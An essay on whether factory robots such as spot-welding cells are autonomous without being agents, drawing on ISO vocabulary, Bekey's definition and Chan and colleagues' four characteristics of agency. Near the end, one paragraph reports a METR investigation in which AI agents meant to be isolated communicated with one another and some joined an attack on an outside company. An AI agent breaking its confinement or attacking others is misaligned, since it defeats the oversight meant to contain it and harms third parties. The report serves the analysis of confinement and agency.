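# Autonomy and agency: why a factory robot can run without an operator and still not be an agent

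## The claim and the terms it uses

A machine has autonomy, in one common sense of the word, if it can run for long periods without a human operator. It has agency to the degree that it pursues goals by means that nobody specified in advance. A machine can have one without the other. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* that many factory robots are highly autonomous but do not have agency. Their paper is about the harms to expect from machine-learning systems, and it mentions factory robots only as a contrast, along with a definition of autonomy from the roboticist George Bekey.

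The distinction matters because autonomy and agency raise different worries. When a machine runs without an operator, there may be nobody in a position to stop it if something breaks. A machine that works out its own way to a goal may find one that nobody wanted, even with an operator watching.

### A spot-welding cell

An industrial robot in a car plant usually works inside a robot cell, a station with its own fixtures, sensors, part feeders and safety switches. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* explains that the current international safety standard requires a cell to protect people, but that light curtains or safety scanners can do this instead of a fence. The manufacturer's sheet for ABB's *FlexiCell*, a range of ready-made cells for spot-welding car-body parts, lists the typical contents: an electrical cabinet with the controls, two fixed tables for holding parts, one robot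 with welding equipment, a safety fence and an operator panel, all on a single metal platform.

Spot welding joins sheets of steel by clamping them between two electrodes and passing a current through them. To program a robot to do this, a programmer switches it to manual mode, uses a teach pendant (a hand-held control unit) to drive the arm to each weld in turn, and stores each position. The programmer may be standing within reach of the arm, so OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, gives a speed limit of 250 millimetres per second for this work. The arm moves only while the programmer holds a switch in its middle position, and stops if the programmer lets go or clenches it. The stored positions, together with instructions such as "close the gun" or "wait for the clamp signal", make up the task program.

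The programmer then leaves the cell and the robot goes into automatic mode. From there the cycle runs like this:

1. A conveyor, a worker or another robot delivers a car body, or a section of one, to the fixture, whose clamps hold the metal in the same place every time.
2. Sensors signal to the controller that a part is present and that the clamps have closed.
3. The controller selects the program for that model of car and replays the stored positions. At each one the gun closes, welds and opens.
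4. The arm returns to its home position, where a cutter cleans the electrode tips.
5. The clamps open, an unloader takes the welded part away, and the next one arrives.
6. If a check fails, because the fixture is empty or somebody has opened a gate, the cell stops and waits for a person.

Real cells differ mainly in how much of this people do. *Four KUKA robotic welding cells for re-engineered manufacturing area at Rover Swindon* (1998), a short trade-journal report, describes a cell in which one robot welded six variants of a car's side frame, with 20 to 22 spots on each. The control system sensed whether the fixture held an assembly and ran the matching sequence, but workers loaded the fixtures by hand and an operator pressed a button to start each sequence. Elsewhere on the same line, a conveyor fed a robot that picked up each part and held it to a fixed welder for about 42 welds in 90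 seconds. Volvo Trucks' training material for a station that builds truck underbodies describes robots doing more of the work. They fetch the floor skin and the structure from conveyors, apply sealer, carry the assembly to the fixture, weld it and move it to the next fixture. How long an arm can run alone depends on the feeders and fixtures around it at least as much as on the arm itself.

The checks in such a cell are narrow. OSHA describes an accident in which a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. Cleaning it restored the beam, which was the condition for the robot to resume its programmed path, whether or not anyone was in the way. The sensor sent the signal to resume, and the robot struck the worker.

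### The people around the robot

The designer of a cell, often a specialist firm called an integrator, chooses the robot and lays out the fixtures, sensors and safeguards. The programmer writes the task program. The operator directs the cell while it runs and steps in when needed. The maintenance technician repairs and recalibrates the robot. In practice these jobs overlap. OSHA, for example, counts touching up programs among the tasks of maintenance workers.

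The word "operator" needs the most care, since the usual definition of autonomy depends on the operator's absence. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the field's reference vocabulary as ISO 8373. ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021) defines the operator as the "person designated to start, monitor and stop the intended operation", and has a separate entry for the task programmer. A draft of the next edition, ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), blurs the distinction between the two by letting the operator change parameters and programs. The introduction to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) uses "operators" even more broadly, for all the working adults whom an employer allows into the workplace. In *ROSA* (2026), a paper on fleets of general-purpose robots running on large AI models, human operators handle exceptions. Amazon's warehouses already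 have people in that role, who can intervene when a robot fails to complete an action or reaches a safety-critical state.

These differences change what "without an operator" means. If everyone on the premises is an operator, a robot runs without one only in an empty building. If the operator is the person who starts, monitors and stops the work, a robot can run without one while a technician sits beside the fence, as was once normal. OSHA (1987) observed that robots had brought a new type of employee into industry, the corrective maintenance worker, who was normally present while the robots ran. The claim about factory robots makes most sense if "operator" has the narrow meaning of someone who directs the machine or steps in during the run, not someone who designed, programmed or repairs it.

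### What ISO means by an industrial robot and by autonomy

ISO's 2021 vocabulary defines an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator, programmable in three or more axes". A manipulator is a mechanism of jointed or sliding segments, usually an arm. The robot can be fixed in place or mounted on a mobile platform, and it is for use in "automation applications in an industrial environment". Being reprogrammable distinguishes it from machines such as a stamping press. The same arm can weld this year and paint the next, once somebody has changed the tool and written a new program.

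ISO defines autonomy as the "ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention". According to a note on the definition, autonomy comes in degrees, which one can evaluate by the quality of the machine's decisions and by its independence from people. The welding cell meets the definition, since welding the body is the intended task, the part-present signal provides the sensing, and nobody intervenes during a sequence. ISO sets no minimum duration, so the Rover robot qualifies as autonomous during each sequence even if an operator presses a button before the next one. The claim about factory robots uses a stricter sense, operational autonomy, which means running without a human operator for long periods.

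ISO's definitions do not clearly settle whether industrial robots are autonomous. *Mutation Testing for Industrial Robotic Systems* (2025) takes the definition of an industrial robot to place such machines "on the autonomy spectrum" even when people supervise or constrain the task, but the only wording in that definition on this point is "automatically controlled". ISO's general definition of a robot supports the claim better, because it refers to a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy", and the 2025 draft explicitly lists industrial robots as one class of robot. The same draft distinguishes automatic mode, in which a robot executes programmed tasks, from autonomous mode, in which it accomplishes an assigned mission without direct human intervention. Under these definitions, an industrial arm that replays taught positions has a degree of autonomy but operates in automatic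 mode. The draft may still change. The 2021 edition was still current in mid-2026, and ISO closed the vote on its replacement on 1 May of that year.

The two modes reflect a contrast between autonomy and automation. Authors who draw the contrast use "automation" to mean performing a function by rules fixed in advance. Automation works best in a structured environment, one that people have arranged so that the machine meets only situations its designers planned for. The fixture in the welding cell provides some of this structure, because its clamps put the steel in the same place each time and so keep the stored positions correct. OSHA calls a robot's movements predictable provided that the workpiece and the environment stay constant. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026), a survey, finds wide agreement in the literature that classical industrial automation suits repetitive,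 tightly structured work and tends to be brittle under even minor changes of process.

*Mutation Testing for Industrial Robotic Systems* describes factory robots that work in surroundings that are only partly structured and that change over time, such as robots that pick loose parts out of a bin by camera or follow a moving conveyor. A welding arm with taught positions is near the simple end of the range, so it is a good example for a claim about "many" factory robots but not for one about all of them.

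### What agency adds

Chan and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree. One characteristic that increases it is underspecification, the degree to which a system can reach a goal without being told concretely how. They give the example of a literature review. With a search engine, the user types the queries, follows the links, reads the papers and writes up the result. A more agentic system needs only the topic and does the searching and compiling itself, so the user no longer specifies which papers are relevant. An agent in this sense is a system with a notable degree of agency. Chan and colleagues set aside consciousness and moral agency, and they insist that calling a system agentic does not shift any responsibility from people to machines.

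The welding robot in the cell receives its goal along with every weld position, the order of the welds, and the conditions for starting and stopping. A machine with much more agency might receive the drawings of the car and a target for stiffness, then choose where to weld or decide to use glue instead. That would be open-ended goal pursuit, which means working towards an objective when neither the steps nor the range of possible means is fixed beforehand.

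When an ordinary welding arm runs under what ISO's 2025 draft calls pose-to-pose control, the programmer specifies only the positions, and the robot's control program determines how the joints move from each position to the next. Quite possibly nobody has examined that path in advance. But the manufacturer wrote the rule that generates it, usually before installation, and according to the draft only the manufacturer can modify the control program afterwards. This is at most a very slight case of a machine finding its own means.

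### Where the disagreements lie

The definitions of autonomy and agency are disputed, and whether a welding robot counts as autonomous or as an agent depends on which definitions one uses. Bekey defines a machine's autonomy by how long it can run without outside control. Chan and colleagues use his definition to classify factory robots as autonomous, but say they lack agency.

Others would call such robots merely automated. ISO (2022), in a vocabulary for autonomous ships, separates automation from autonomy and applies "automatic" to equipment that can function without human control under specified conditions. A glossary in the National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) reserves "fully autonomous" for operation that also adapts to changing conditions. Textbooks of artificial intelligence, however, often count anything that senses its surroundings and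 acts on them as an agent, which would include a robot cell with a part sensor and a welding gun. The philosopher Daniel Dennett ties agency to behaving intentionally, and people can disagree about whether it helps to describe a welding arm as wanting anything. Philosophers who reserve agency for beings with mental states, and autonomy for beings that choose their own ends, would deny that the robot has either.

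## Bekey's definition: running without outside control for extended periods

George Bekey (1928–2024) was a professor of computer science, electrical engineering and biomedical engineering at the University of Southern California. His textbook *Autonomous Robots* (2005) surveys several hundred machines, from vacuum cleaners to walking humanoids, and often explains how an animal does something before describing the robots that imitate it. At the start of the first chapter, *Autonomy and Control in Animals and Robots*, Bekey writes that autonomy refers to systems that can operate in the real world "without any form of external control for extended periods of time".

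### The parts of the definition

Bekey says a rock is not autonomous, even though it exists in the world and nobody controls it, because it does not operate or show any behaviour. To operate, a system has to perform some function or task. This can be the function its maker intended or an unexpected behaviour that emerges when the machine runs, and Bekey expects more unexpected behaviours as machines become more complex. A welding arm that only carries out its stored program therefore meets this condition.

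Bekey spends less time on the "real-world environment". In *On autonomous robots*, Bekey (1998) had already listed how robots differ from software agents. A robot has mass and inertia, its moving parts meet friction, its parts break, and the world around it changes unpredictably. In the 2005 chapter, the main difference is that a robot has actuators, the motors and other devices it uses to act on its surroundings. The chapter is less clear about how unpredictable those surroundings must be. A robot cell is as physical as a forest, but people have removed most of the unpredictability from it. Bekey seems to count such places, since he credits small teams of robots with full autonomy while they play soccer in the international RoboCup competitions, which he calls structured situations.

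Bekey doesn't specify how long "extended periods" are. His most generous example is the Roomba, a household vacuum cleaner that iRobot began selling in 2002. Once the owner switches it on and selects a small, medium or large room, Bekey considers it "fully autonomous". It moves in a widening spiral until it reaches a wall, follows the wall by sonar, changes direction when it touches a chair leg, and stops at the top of a staircase. Its battery lasts about an hour and a half. If that is long enough, a welding robot that works through a whole shift easily meets the definition. Some roboticists use duration itself as a measure. *Autonomy*, an online document on human-robot interaction, describes a mobile robot's "neglect tolerance", the length of time people can leave it alone.

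### Living things as the model cases

Bekey calls living systems "the prototypes of autonomous systems". An animal survives for long periods in a changing environment and adapts, within limits, to the changes. It maintains its internal structures and processes, finds its own food, and has a variety of behaviours, such as foraging and mating.

These model cases do much more than the definition requires. A welding robot does not look for its own electricity or repair its own joints, and it can clean its electrode tips only because somebody installed a cutter. The comparison with animals could mean that operating for an extended period includes looking after oneself, in which case hardly any machine would be autonomous. Or animals could simply be the clearest examples of something that machines have to a lesser degree. The second reading fits the chapter better, since Bekey speaks of robots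 with "varying degrees of autonomy" and judges the Roomba so generously. Iida (2007), who reviewed the book for the journal *Artificial Life*, applied the higher standard and objected that the hardware did not yet exist for systems that could cope self-sufficiently with complex, changing environments over an extended period.

### How a machine can be autonomous and still under control

Bekey acknowledges that human control of an autonomous robot looks like a contradiction, and he addresses it by dividing control into levels. At the lowest level, the robot's controllers keep its motors stable so that its wheels or legs do not oscillate. At the next level, the robot avoids collisions and carries out behaviours such as gathering objects. People provide input at the highest level, if only to ensure that the robot harms no one, which Bekey compares to implementing the science-fiction writer Isaac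 Asimov's laws of robotics. He writes that in the mobile robots of 2005, low-level control was clearly autonomous, and intermediate control was generally autonomous but might still involve some human input. He expected autonomy to increase even at the highest level.

Power steering, one of his examples, shows how the levels fit together. The driver sets the desired direction by turning the wheel. A controller compares this with the actual direction and runs a motor until the two match. Nobody supervises that correction, but the driver sets its target. Bekey points out that the human body stays at about 37°C without any such target. He means this as a warning against taking analogies between animals and machines too seriously, but it also marks a difference in autonomy, since somebody outside the machine usually sets its target.

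The levels make good sense of how robots work, but they fit poorly with the phrase "any form of external control", because a person who tells a robot what to fetch is controlling it in some form. Three years later, in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a report for the US Office of Naval Research, Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) start from the 2005 definition and concede that its notion of external control is vague. They don't count programming or designing a robot as external control, because some person is always among the causes of a machine's behaviour, and if that were enough to rule out autonomy, no machine could be autonomous. On this account, a robot can be fully autonomous even if its program and its surroundings together determine everything it does.

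Their revised definition still excludes any form of external control, but only "once the machine is activated and at least in some areas of operation". The welding robot's stored weld positions and the worker who switches it on therefore no longer disqualify it. The words "at least in some areas of operation" also allow for machines that people control only in some respects. The US Air Force's Predator drone counts as a robot with some autonomy because it makes some navigational decisions itself, although people mostly fly it by remote control and it makes no decisions to strike.

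### What Bekey says about factory robots

In the 2005 chapter, a robot is a machine that senses, thinks and acts. Industrial arms that weld, paint or move parts are robots only if they do all three, and early ones did not. Engineers developed the first manipulators during and shortly after the Second World War to handle radioactive material. A person controlled them directly with a joystick or an instrumented glove. Industrial arms came later. To teach an early painting arm, a master painter moved it and its spray gun along the path he wanted. The system recorded the motion and repeated it "exactly, time after time", but it had no sensors and could not reason.

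Bekey does not call these machines autonomous, and they did not meet his definition of a robot. He first links autonomy to industrial arms when he discusses sensors. By 2005 manufacturers were equipping most industrial robots with cameras, other sensors and on-board processors, and he says this equipment allows for "some autonomy".

Bekey considers most robots of the time not fully autonomous, because they could not survive and do useful work in the real world for extended periods "except under highly structured situations". He adds that robots can do both where the environment is stable enough and the disturbances are mild. A factory robot cell is an obvious example of such a situation, though he does not name factories at this point. The passage leaves open whether structure makes a robot fully autonomous or only lets it survive and work without full autonomy, but his remark about robot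 soccer suggests that a robot in a structured setting can be fully autonomous.

The old painting robot is a difficult case for the definition. Once the painter had taught it, it performed a useful function in the physical world without anyone steering it. If programming does not count as external control, nothing in the chapter's opening sentence rules out calling the robot autonomous. But Bekey associates autonomy with sensing and processing, which the robot lacked.

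Lin and colleagues explain why they want autonomy to mean more than the absence of people. One proposal measures autonomy by how long a system goes before it checks back with a human. An armed landmine never checks back, so by this measure its autonomy is infinite. They accept that the measure may be useful in some technical discussions, but think it irrelevant to ethics and risk, where the problems come from a system's ability to make choices that nobody foresaw or wanted. They also find it legally and ethically incoherent to call unthinking objects such as landmines and toasters autonomous. Their spectrum of autonomy has bacteria at the bottom, as "unthinking automatons", children and some robots in the middle, and moral agents at the top. This differs from the 2005 chapter, which took living systems in general as its model. By 2008, a machine needed both freedom from outside control and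 at least the appearance of deliberation to count as autonomous in Bekey's sense.

In the 1998 article, Bekey described a robot as a machine that senses, thinks and acts, "i.e., an agent", and called autonomous robots "the intelligent agents par excellence". He used "agent" broadly enough to include every robot, and did not use his definition to separate autonomy from agency. Chan and colleagues mean something narrower by agency when they use a definition credited to him to say that factory robots are autonomous but lack agency.

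### The wording that others quote

Chan and colleagues credit Bekey's 2005 book with describing autonomy as the "ability to operate without a human operator for a protracted period of ...", which differs from the sentence that opens his chapter. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) quote the same words in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* and present them as the broad understanding of autonomy in robotics and human-robot interaction. They cite both Bekey's book and Kim, Anthis and Sebo's *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) for the wording.

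The quoted words do not appear in the chapter where Bekey introduces his definition, although they may come from a later one. They do not appear in the paper by Kim and colleagues either, which does not cite Bekey. Kim and colleagues do support the general idea, since they too report that roboticists mostly understand autonomy as the absence of an operator. Feng and colleagues may have found the wording in Chan and colleagues, whom they cite elsewhere on the harms of autonomous AI, but this is a guess.

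Both wordings require the robot to run for a long time ("protracted" or "extended"), but the quoted one rules out only human control, while Bekey's own rules out "any form of external control", including control by another machine. Suppose a central computer controls which program a welding robot runs and when it starts and stops. The robot has no human operator, so it is autonomous under the quoted wording. Under Bekey's own, the answer depends on what counts as part of the system. The arm by itself is under outside control, but if the system includes the computer, it may be controlling itself.

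Bekey's phrase also raises the question of whether programmers count as outside control, and he and his co-authors later had to exempt them. The question hardly comes up if the definition uses "a human operator" instead, because a programmer who has left the cell is not operating anything. This makes the operator wording simpler to apply, at least where people agree on who the operator is. It also covers more machines. The early painting robot, which could neither sense nor reason, qualifies if it ran long enough, and a landmine arguably does too.

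The quoted wording also omits Bekey's reference to the real world, which makes it easier to apply to software. Feng and colleagues build on that wording to define an AI agent's autonomy as how far its developers designed it to operate without user involvement. The user can be a person or another AI agent, so their definition, like Bekey's but unlike the wording they quote, includes control by another machine.

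### Rival definitions from the same period

Bekey's definition of autonomy requires less than most others. Beer, Fisk and Rogers collected definitions from eight works on robots and software agents in *Toward a Psychological Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, a technical report from the Georgia Institute of Technology. They found that the definitions differed on whether the machine should modify its own operations, whether it should deal with an unpredictable environment, who should set its goals, and how much outside control it could be under.

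Murphy's definition, from 2000, most resembles the wording now credited to Bekey. It requires a robot to operate under all reasonable conditions "without requiring recourse to a human operator". But Murphy also requires the robot to adapt when the lights go out or a part breaks, and still reach its goal. In their standard textbook on artificial intelligence, Russell and Norvig require an autonomous agent to learn, so that it can make up for gaps and errors in its initial knowledge. Alami and colleagues want a robot that can refine or modify its task as circumstances change. Franklin and Graesser say an autonomous agent pursues "its own agenda", whereas in Huang's definition the human operators assign the goals. Thrun treats autonomy as the ability to accommodate variation in the environment. He reports that researchers often measure it by comparing the average time between failures with how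 much the environment can vary.

A welding arm that replays taught positions does badly on most of these definitions. It does not learn, revise its task or have an agenda, and a broken part stops it. On Thrun's measure it might run for a very long time between failures, but only because the fixture allows almost no variation. Bekey's definition includes nothing about goals, learning or adaptation, and is probably the easiest of the eight for such an arm to satisfy. The claim that factory robots are highly autonomous therefore depends a good deal on choosing this definition or the looser operator-based one.

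Beer and colleagues thought none of the eight definitions covered everything important, and they proposed two of their own. The weak version is the extent to which a system can carry out its own operations without external control, which is close to Bekey's definition without the duration. The strong version, for robots, is the extent to which a robot can sense its environment, plan and act to reach a goal, with little or no external control. Either the robot or somebody else may set the goal. *LLMSat* (2024), a thesis on autonomous spacecraft, quotes a similar definition from NASA, which describes a system that achieves goals "while operating independently of external control".

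### How common the operator-based sense is

The best count comes from Kim and colleagues' review of human-robot interaction research. They searched two conferences and two journals for work up to the end of July 2023 with "autonomy" or a related word in the title, abstract or keywords. After removing 262 short items, such as extended abstracts and videos, they had 500 papers. Of these, 238 used "autonomous" only as a label, as in "autonomous robot", 16 discussed robot autonomy only when summarising earlier work, and 11 were about human autonomy. The remaining 235 stated or implied a definition. About three quarters of those (178) used what Kim and colleagues call operational autonomy, meaning that the robot needs little or no involvement from a human operator while it runs.

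The figure is inexact. Only 98 of the 235 papers stated a definition outright, and the reviewers inferred the rest. Four researchers worked through the first 40 papers together to agree on a procedure, but a single researcher categorised most of the others. The category is also broad. As an example of operational autonomy, Kim and colleagues quote the definition from *Toward a framework for levels of robot autonomy in human-robot interaction* (Beer, Fisk and Rogers, 2014), the journal version of the technical report, although that definition includes the phrase "external control" and requires a goal. They would probably have put Bekey's sentence in the same group. The count therefore doesn't distinguish the absence of an operator from the absence of control. The papers also come from a field that studies people and robots together, so its researchers may think of the operator more readily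 than other engineers do.

*A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (2024) similarly reports that the most common definitions of autonomy describe a system that can operate and make decisions without people. They differ mainly in whether they rule out continuous human involvement, direct human involvement or any human input. A smaller group equates autonomy with the ability to learn and adapt.

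Kim and colleagues think the common usage is too narrow and distinguish six forms of autonomy. The counts below add up to more than 235 because one paper could use several forms.

| Form of autonomy | What it measures | Papers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | How little a human operator is involved during the run | 178 | A vacuum cleaner covers a room without help |
| Shared | How far the operator and the robot both take part in the task, together or in turns | 49 | An arm picks items off a shelf while a person sets its speed and direction |
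| Cognitive | How far the robot reasons, decides and learns | 34 | A robot reconsiders how to handle an object when the operator's goals fail |
| Non-deterministic | How much of the robot's behaviour people leave unspecified before the run | 18 | A robot receives a destination and finds its own route |
| Physical | How freely the robot moves and how well it supplies its own energy | 4 | A drone recharges itself so that it can keep flying |
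| Intentional | How far the robot works towards a goal that it represents internally | 3 | A robot chooses the moves most likely to win a game |

The operational form differs from the definition credited to Bekey in that it has no minimum duration. It also makes no reference to goals. Many earlier scales treated control as a fixed quantity: if the human did 90 per cent of the work, the robot did the other 10. Kim and colleagues measure the human's and the robot's involvement separately. Their clearest case is a robot that wanders at random. It has no operator, so its operational autonomy is complete. But if it has no internal representation of any purpose, it has no intentional autonomy, and its path depends on chance or on whatever it encounters. A drone swarm can be the reverse, with both the operator and the robots heavily involved.

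Unlike the wandering robot's movements, those of a welding arm with taught positions serve a purpose. It is less clear whether the arm represents that purpose, since its controller stores the next position but perhaps nothing that corresponds to a finished car body. Its non-deterministic autonomy is low, because Kim and colleagues associate "pre-programmed" with the bottom of that scale. What Chan and colleagues call underspecification, one of the marks of agency, is close to the top of the same scale. Kim and colleagues could therefore describe the arm as having much of one kind of autonomy and very little of another, without mentioning agency.

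They admit that they do not know how to measure the non-deterministic kind. Possible measures include the number of "if" statements in the robot's code, the variety of environments it might run in, and how sophisticated its methods of choosing actions are. But they note that in each case the program would still determine what the robot does in a given situation.

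## The view that factory robots are autonomous but not agents

Kim and colleagues can describe the welding arm without the word "agency". Chan and colleagues use the word to argue against the view that designers control what their programs do. They quote researchers who hold this view, or who describe algorithms as basically instructions for a computer. Chan and colleagues accept that such descriptions are accurate for many purposes. But in machine learning, developers often supply a goal and a learning method without specifying how the system should reach that goal. Chan and colleagues want a word for the resulting behaviour. They distinguish it from mistakes and bugs, which are also outside the designers' control but don't come from a system working out how to reach a goal.

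A welding robot fits the older description well, because people wrote down nearly everything it does.

### Four characteristics of increasing agency

Chan and colleagues decline to define agency as something a system either has or lacks. They list four characteristics and say that a system has more agency the more of these it has, "particularly in combination":

- Underspecification is the degree to which a system can accomplish a goal that operators or designers give it, without a concrete specification of how.
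- Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world without a human mediating or intervening.
- Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if somebody had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- Long-term planning is the degree to which its design or training leads it to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or to make predictions over a long time horizon.

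Their example of the literature review involves at least three of these. A user who gives the system only a topic leaves more unspecified than one who uses a search engine. The system also acts more directly, because nobody clicks or copies anything between the request and the finished document. It probably plans more too, since the bibliographies worth checking depend on the papers it has already found. The difference in goal-directedness is less clear, because engineers also build search engines to do well on measurable objectives. Chan and colleagues point out that the user of the more convenient system would no longer be able to specify which papers were relevant.

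Chan and colleagues also compare agency to the relationship that economists study in principal-agent theory. A principal, such as a homeowner, delegates a task to an agent, such as a builder, who acts on the homeowner's behalf, perhaps over many months. The two have different information and incentives, and the homeowner does not tell the builder how to do the work. Chan and colleagues treat people as the principal and the algorithmic system as the agent, and say they consider such systems to have agency in this sense.

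These ideas support a better argument about factory robots than the one sentence that Chan and colleagues devote to them. It goes as follows:

1. A machine is autonomous if it runs without a human operator for long periods.
2. Running without an operator gives a machine a high score on directness of impact, but not necessarily on the other three characteristics.
3. A machine is an agent only if it combines several of the characteristics to a notable degree, including some freedom over how it reaches its goal.
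4. Many factory robots run without an operator for long periods but have almost no such freedom.
5. Many factory robots are therefore autonomous without being agents.

Step 2 follows Chan and colleagues, in whose framework autonomy "corresponds most closely to directness of impact" and overlaps somewhat with the rest. They think "autonomy" covers several things that are better kept separate. Step 3 goes further than they do, but it fits the comparison with a builder, because a homeowner who dictated every cut and every nail would be operating the builder more than delegating to one. Step 4 is a factual claim, and the welding cell is a fair test of it.

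### How the welding cell scores

The cell scores high on directness of impact because it fuses the sheets without anyone approving the weld first. At Rover, a worker pressed a button to start each sequence, but the robot still acted on the steel directly. An AI model that recommends weld positions to an engineer has much less direct impact, since nothing happens to any car until the engineer acts. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, a philosophical account of which AI systems are agents, Dung borrows this characteristic from Chan and colleagues and calls it efficacy. Dung gives the highest score to systems that act on the physical world to achieve their goals without human assistance or monitoring, and says that a language model that only outputs text lacks even minimal efficacy.

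The welding cell scores low on underspecification because the programmer stored every weld position in advance. According to OSHA, programmers set up most robots this way. The controller's remaining choices follow prewritten rules.

This low score depends on whose instructions count. The worker who presses the start button specifies nothing about how to weld. From that worker's side, the robot receives a loose assembly and returns a welded one, much as the literature-review system receives a topic and returns a review. If only the operator's instructions counted, the welding cell would score high on underspecification, and so would a washing machine. The definition leaves open whose instructions count, and Chan and colleagues describe the literature review from the user's side. But they also emphasise that the designers of the learning systems they discuss did not specify how to complete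 the tasks, and they say the word "agency" stresses the lack of explicit or low-level instructions. The programmer's instructions must therefore count too, and the welding robot scores low because it has many of them.

The cell also scores low on planning. Its steps depend on one another, since the clamps have to close before the gun does and the arm has to withdraw before the clamps open, but the programmer worked out that order. The controller makes only small decisions, such as which program to run and whether to stop, and it predicts nothing. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey et al., 2025), a survey of 67 systems that uses the same four characteristics, describes planning as reasoning about how to approach a problem, constructing a plan and executing it step by step. The welding cell does only the last of these. Dung adds that acting on the relation between means and ends contributes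 to agency only if the system has learned that relation, but in the cell, people programmed it in.

Goal-directedness is harder to judge. The cell scores high on a literal reading of the definition, because people designed it to achieve a quantifiable objective, such as putting 22 spots in the right places on every side frame, and it acts that way. But a stamping press would also score high, so the characteristic would hardly distinguish one production machine from another.

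Dung's version is more demanding. A system is minimally goal-directed if it aims for certain states in many kinds of situation and maintains them despite disturbances. Following Dennett, Dung thinks a system has a goal if attributing the goal helps people predict, understand or control its behaviour. Bacteria qualify because they reliably avoid harmful stimuli, but a pocket calculator does not because it neither seeks nor maintains any state.

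The welding arm falls somewhere between the bacterium and the calculator. If somebody shifts the fixture by five centimetres without triggering a sensor, the arm welds where the metal used to be. If the part is missing, the cell waits instead of looking for one. In these respects the arm does not pursue the goal of producing a welded car. But if something pushes the arm slightly away from its commanded position, its motors push back, so it makes some sense to say that the arm aims to hold its position.

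On Dung's account, this uncertain score decides whether the cell is an agent, because a system with no goal-directedness is not an agent and a system with a little may be a minimal one. The argument from the four characteristics depends less on the score, because even a cell scored generously for goal-directedness has almost no control over how it does its work.

Other robot cells could score higher on agency. *RoboBallet* (2025) describes a learned planner, intended for manufacturing, for several robot arms that share a workspace. The planner learned from randomly generated layouts through reinforcement learning, in which a system uses trial and error to increase a numerical reward. It can plan for new layouts with different obstacles, robot placements and target positions. People still specify where the arms have to go, but the planner works out the schedule and the movements, which programmers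 otherwise do by hand at high cost. A cell run this way might need an operator no more often than an ordinary welding cell. But it would have more agency by the standard of Chan and colleagues, because people specify less of the method and the system does more planning.

### Confinement to the factory

Chan and colleagues argue that factory robots lack agency because the robots operate "strictly within the confines of a factory" and because their actions "affect only the intended outcome", for example the product. They do not mention underspecification or planning in this explanation.

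Moving the robot out of the factory without changing it tests the effect of confinement. Suppose somebody bolts the welding arm to the ground in a public square and runs the same program. Its stored positions no longer correspond to any metal, so the welding gun closes on air or on whatever happens to be there. The arm is now useless and more dangerous, but it has no more freedom than before to choose how it reaches a goal. Its autonomy may even have fallen. *Active Inference* (2026), a paper on how to measure agency in AI systems, gives a similar example of a robot that is highly autonomous on a structured factory floor but not in a chaotic public space. Confinement seems to matter more to the robot's autonomy than to its agency.

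Suppose engineers install a strong AI model on a computer with no network connection and give it the design task described earlier, with only the drawings of the car and a target for stiffness. The model tests designs in simulation, drops the weak ones and displays a plan on the screen. It is more tightly confined than any welding robot, and it scores low on directness because people have to carry out the plan. But nobody told it how to proceed, and each of its steps depended on earlier ones. Most people who use the four characteristics would say that it has much more agency than the robot arm.

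The table compares these cases. The scores are rough judgements, and the one for goal-directedness uses Dung's more demanding sense.

| System | Confined? | Underspecification | Directness | Goal-directedness | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welding arm in its cell | Yes | Low | High | Arguable | Low |
| The same arm and program in a public square | No | Low | High | Arguable | Low |
| Several arms in a cell with a learned planner | Yes | Medium | High | Medium | Medium |
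| Capable planner in a locked box | Yes | High | Low | High | High |

Some of the systems that Chan and colleagues present as increasingly agentic are confined too. DreamerV3 learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human data to imitate, and Cicero reached human-level performance at Diplomacy, a board game of tactics and negotiation. Both act only inside a game. Chan and colleagues also cite Google and DeepMind's use of reinforcement learning to control data-centre cooling as an example of companies deploying such systems, but a program that cools one building is about as confined as a welding robot in a factory.

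Confinement still has some merit as a reason to deny that factory robots are agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a way of building AI without agency, identifies three "pillars of agency": intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, which are the actions open to a system. All three come in degrees, but removing any one is supposed to eliminate agency. A system with more affordances has more choices to make, and more complex ones. Feng and colleagues similarly say that an AI agent may have low agency if the only tool it can use is a calculator. A factory that leaves a robot with hardly any options therefore limits the robot's agency.

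If agency depends on how many options a robot has, the walls around it don't matter. A welding arm stands within reach of clamps, loose sheets and a tool for cutting electrodes, and a more capable controller could use them in many ways that the stored program does not. Having few options also reduces agency without necessarily eliminating it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* applies the phrase "narrow agentic AI" to systems that can only drive a car or run the robotic equipment in a drug-discovery laboratory.

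On a more charitable reading, "the confines of a factory" means a closed world, where the designers have already settled what everything is and what it is for. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) makes an open environment part of its definition of agency. An environment is open in this sense if the system has to interpret what it observes and what it can do, because no complete model of the task specifies which things are relevant or what effects they will have. Unpredictability alone does not make an environment open. A welding cell is nearly the opposite of an open environment. This reading improves the argument, but mostly by making it a point about underspecification, since a robot in a closed world has nothing left to work out. It also gives the right answer about the arm in the public square, which is still not an agent because it interprets none of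 its surroundings, even though they are open.

A capable system is also harder to confine than a welding arm. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated with one another although they were meant to be isolated, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company. These systems had much more agency than their intended isolation suggested.

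### Effects beyond the product

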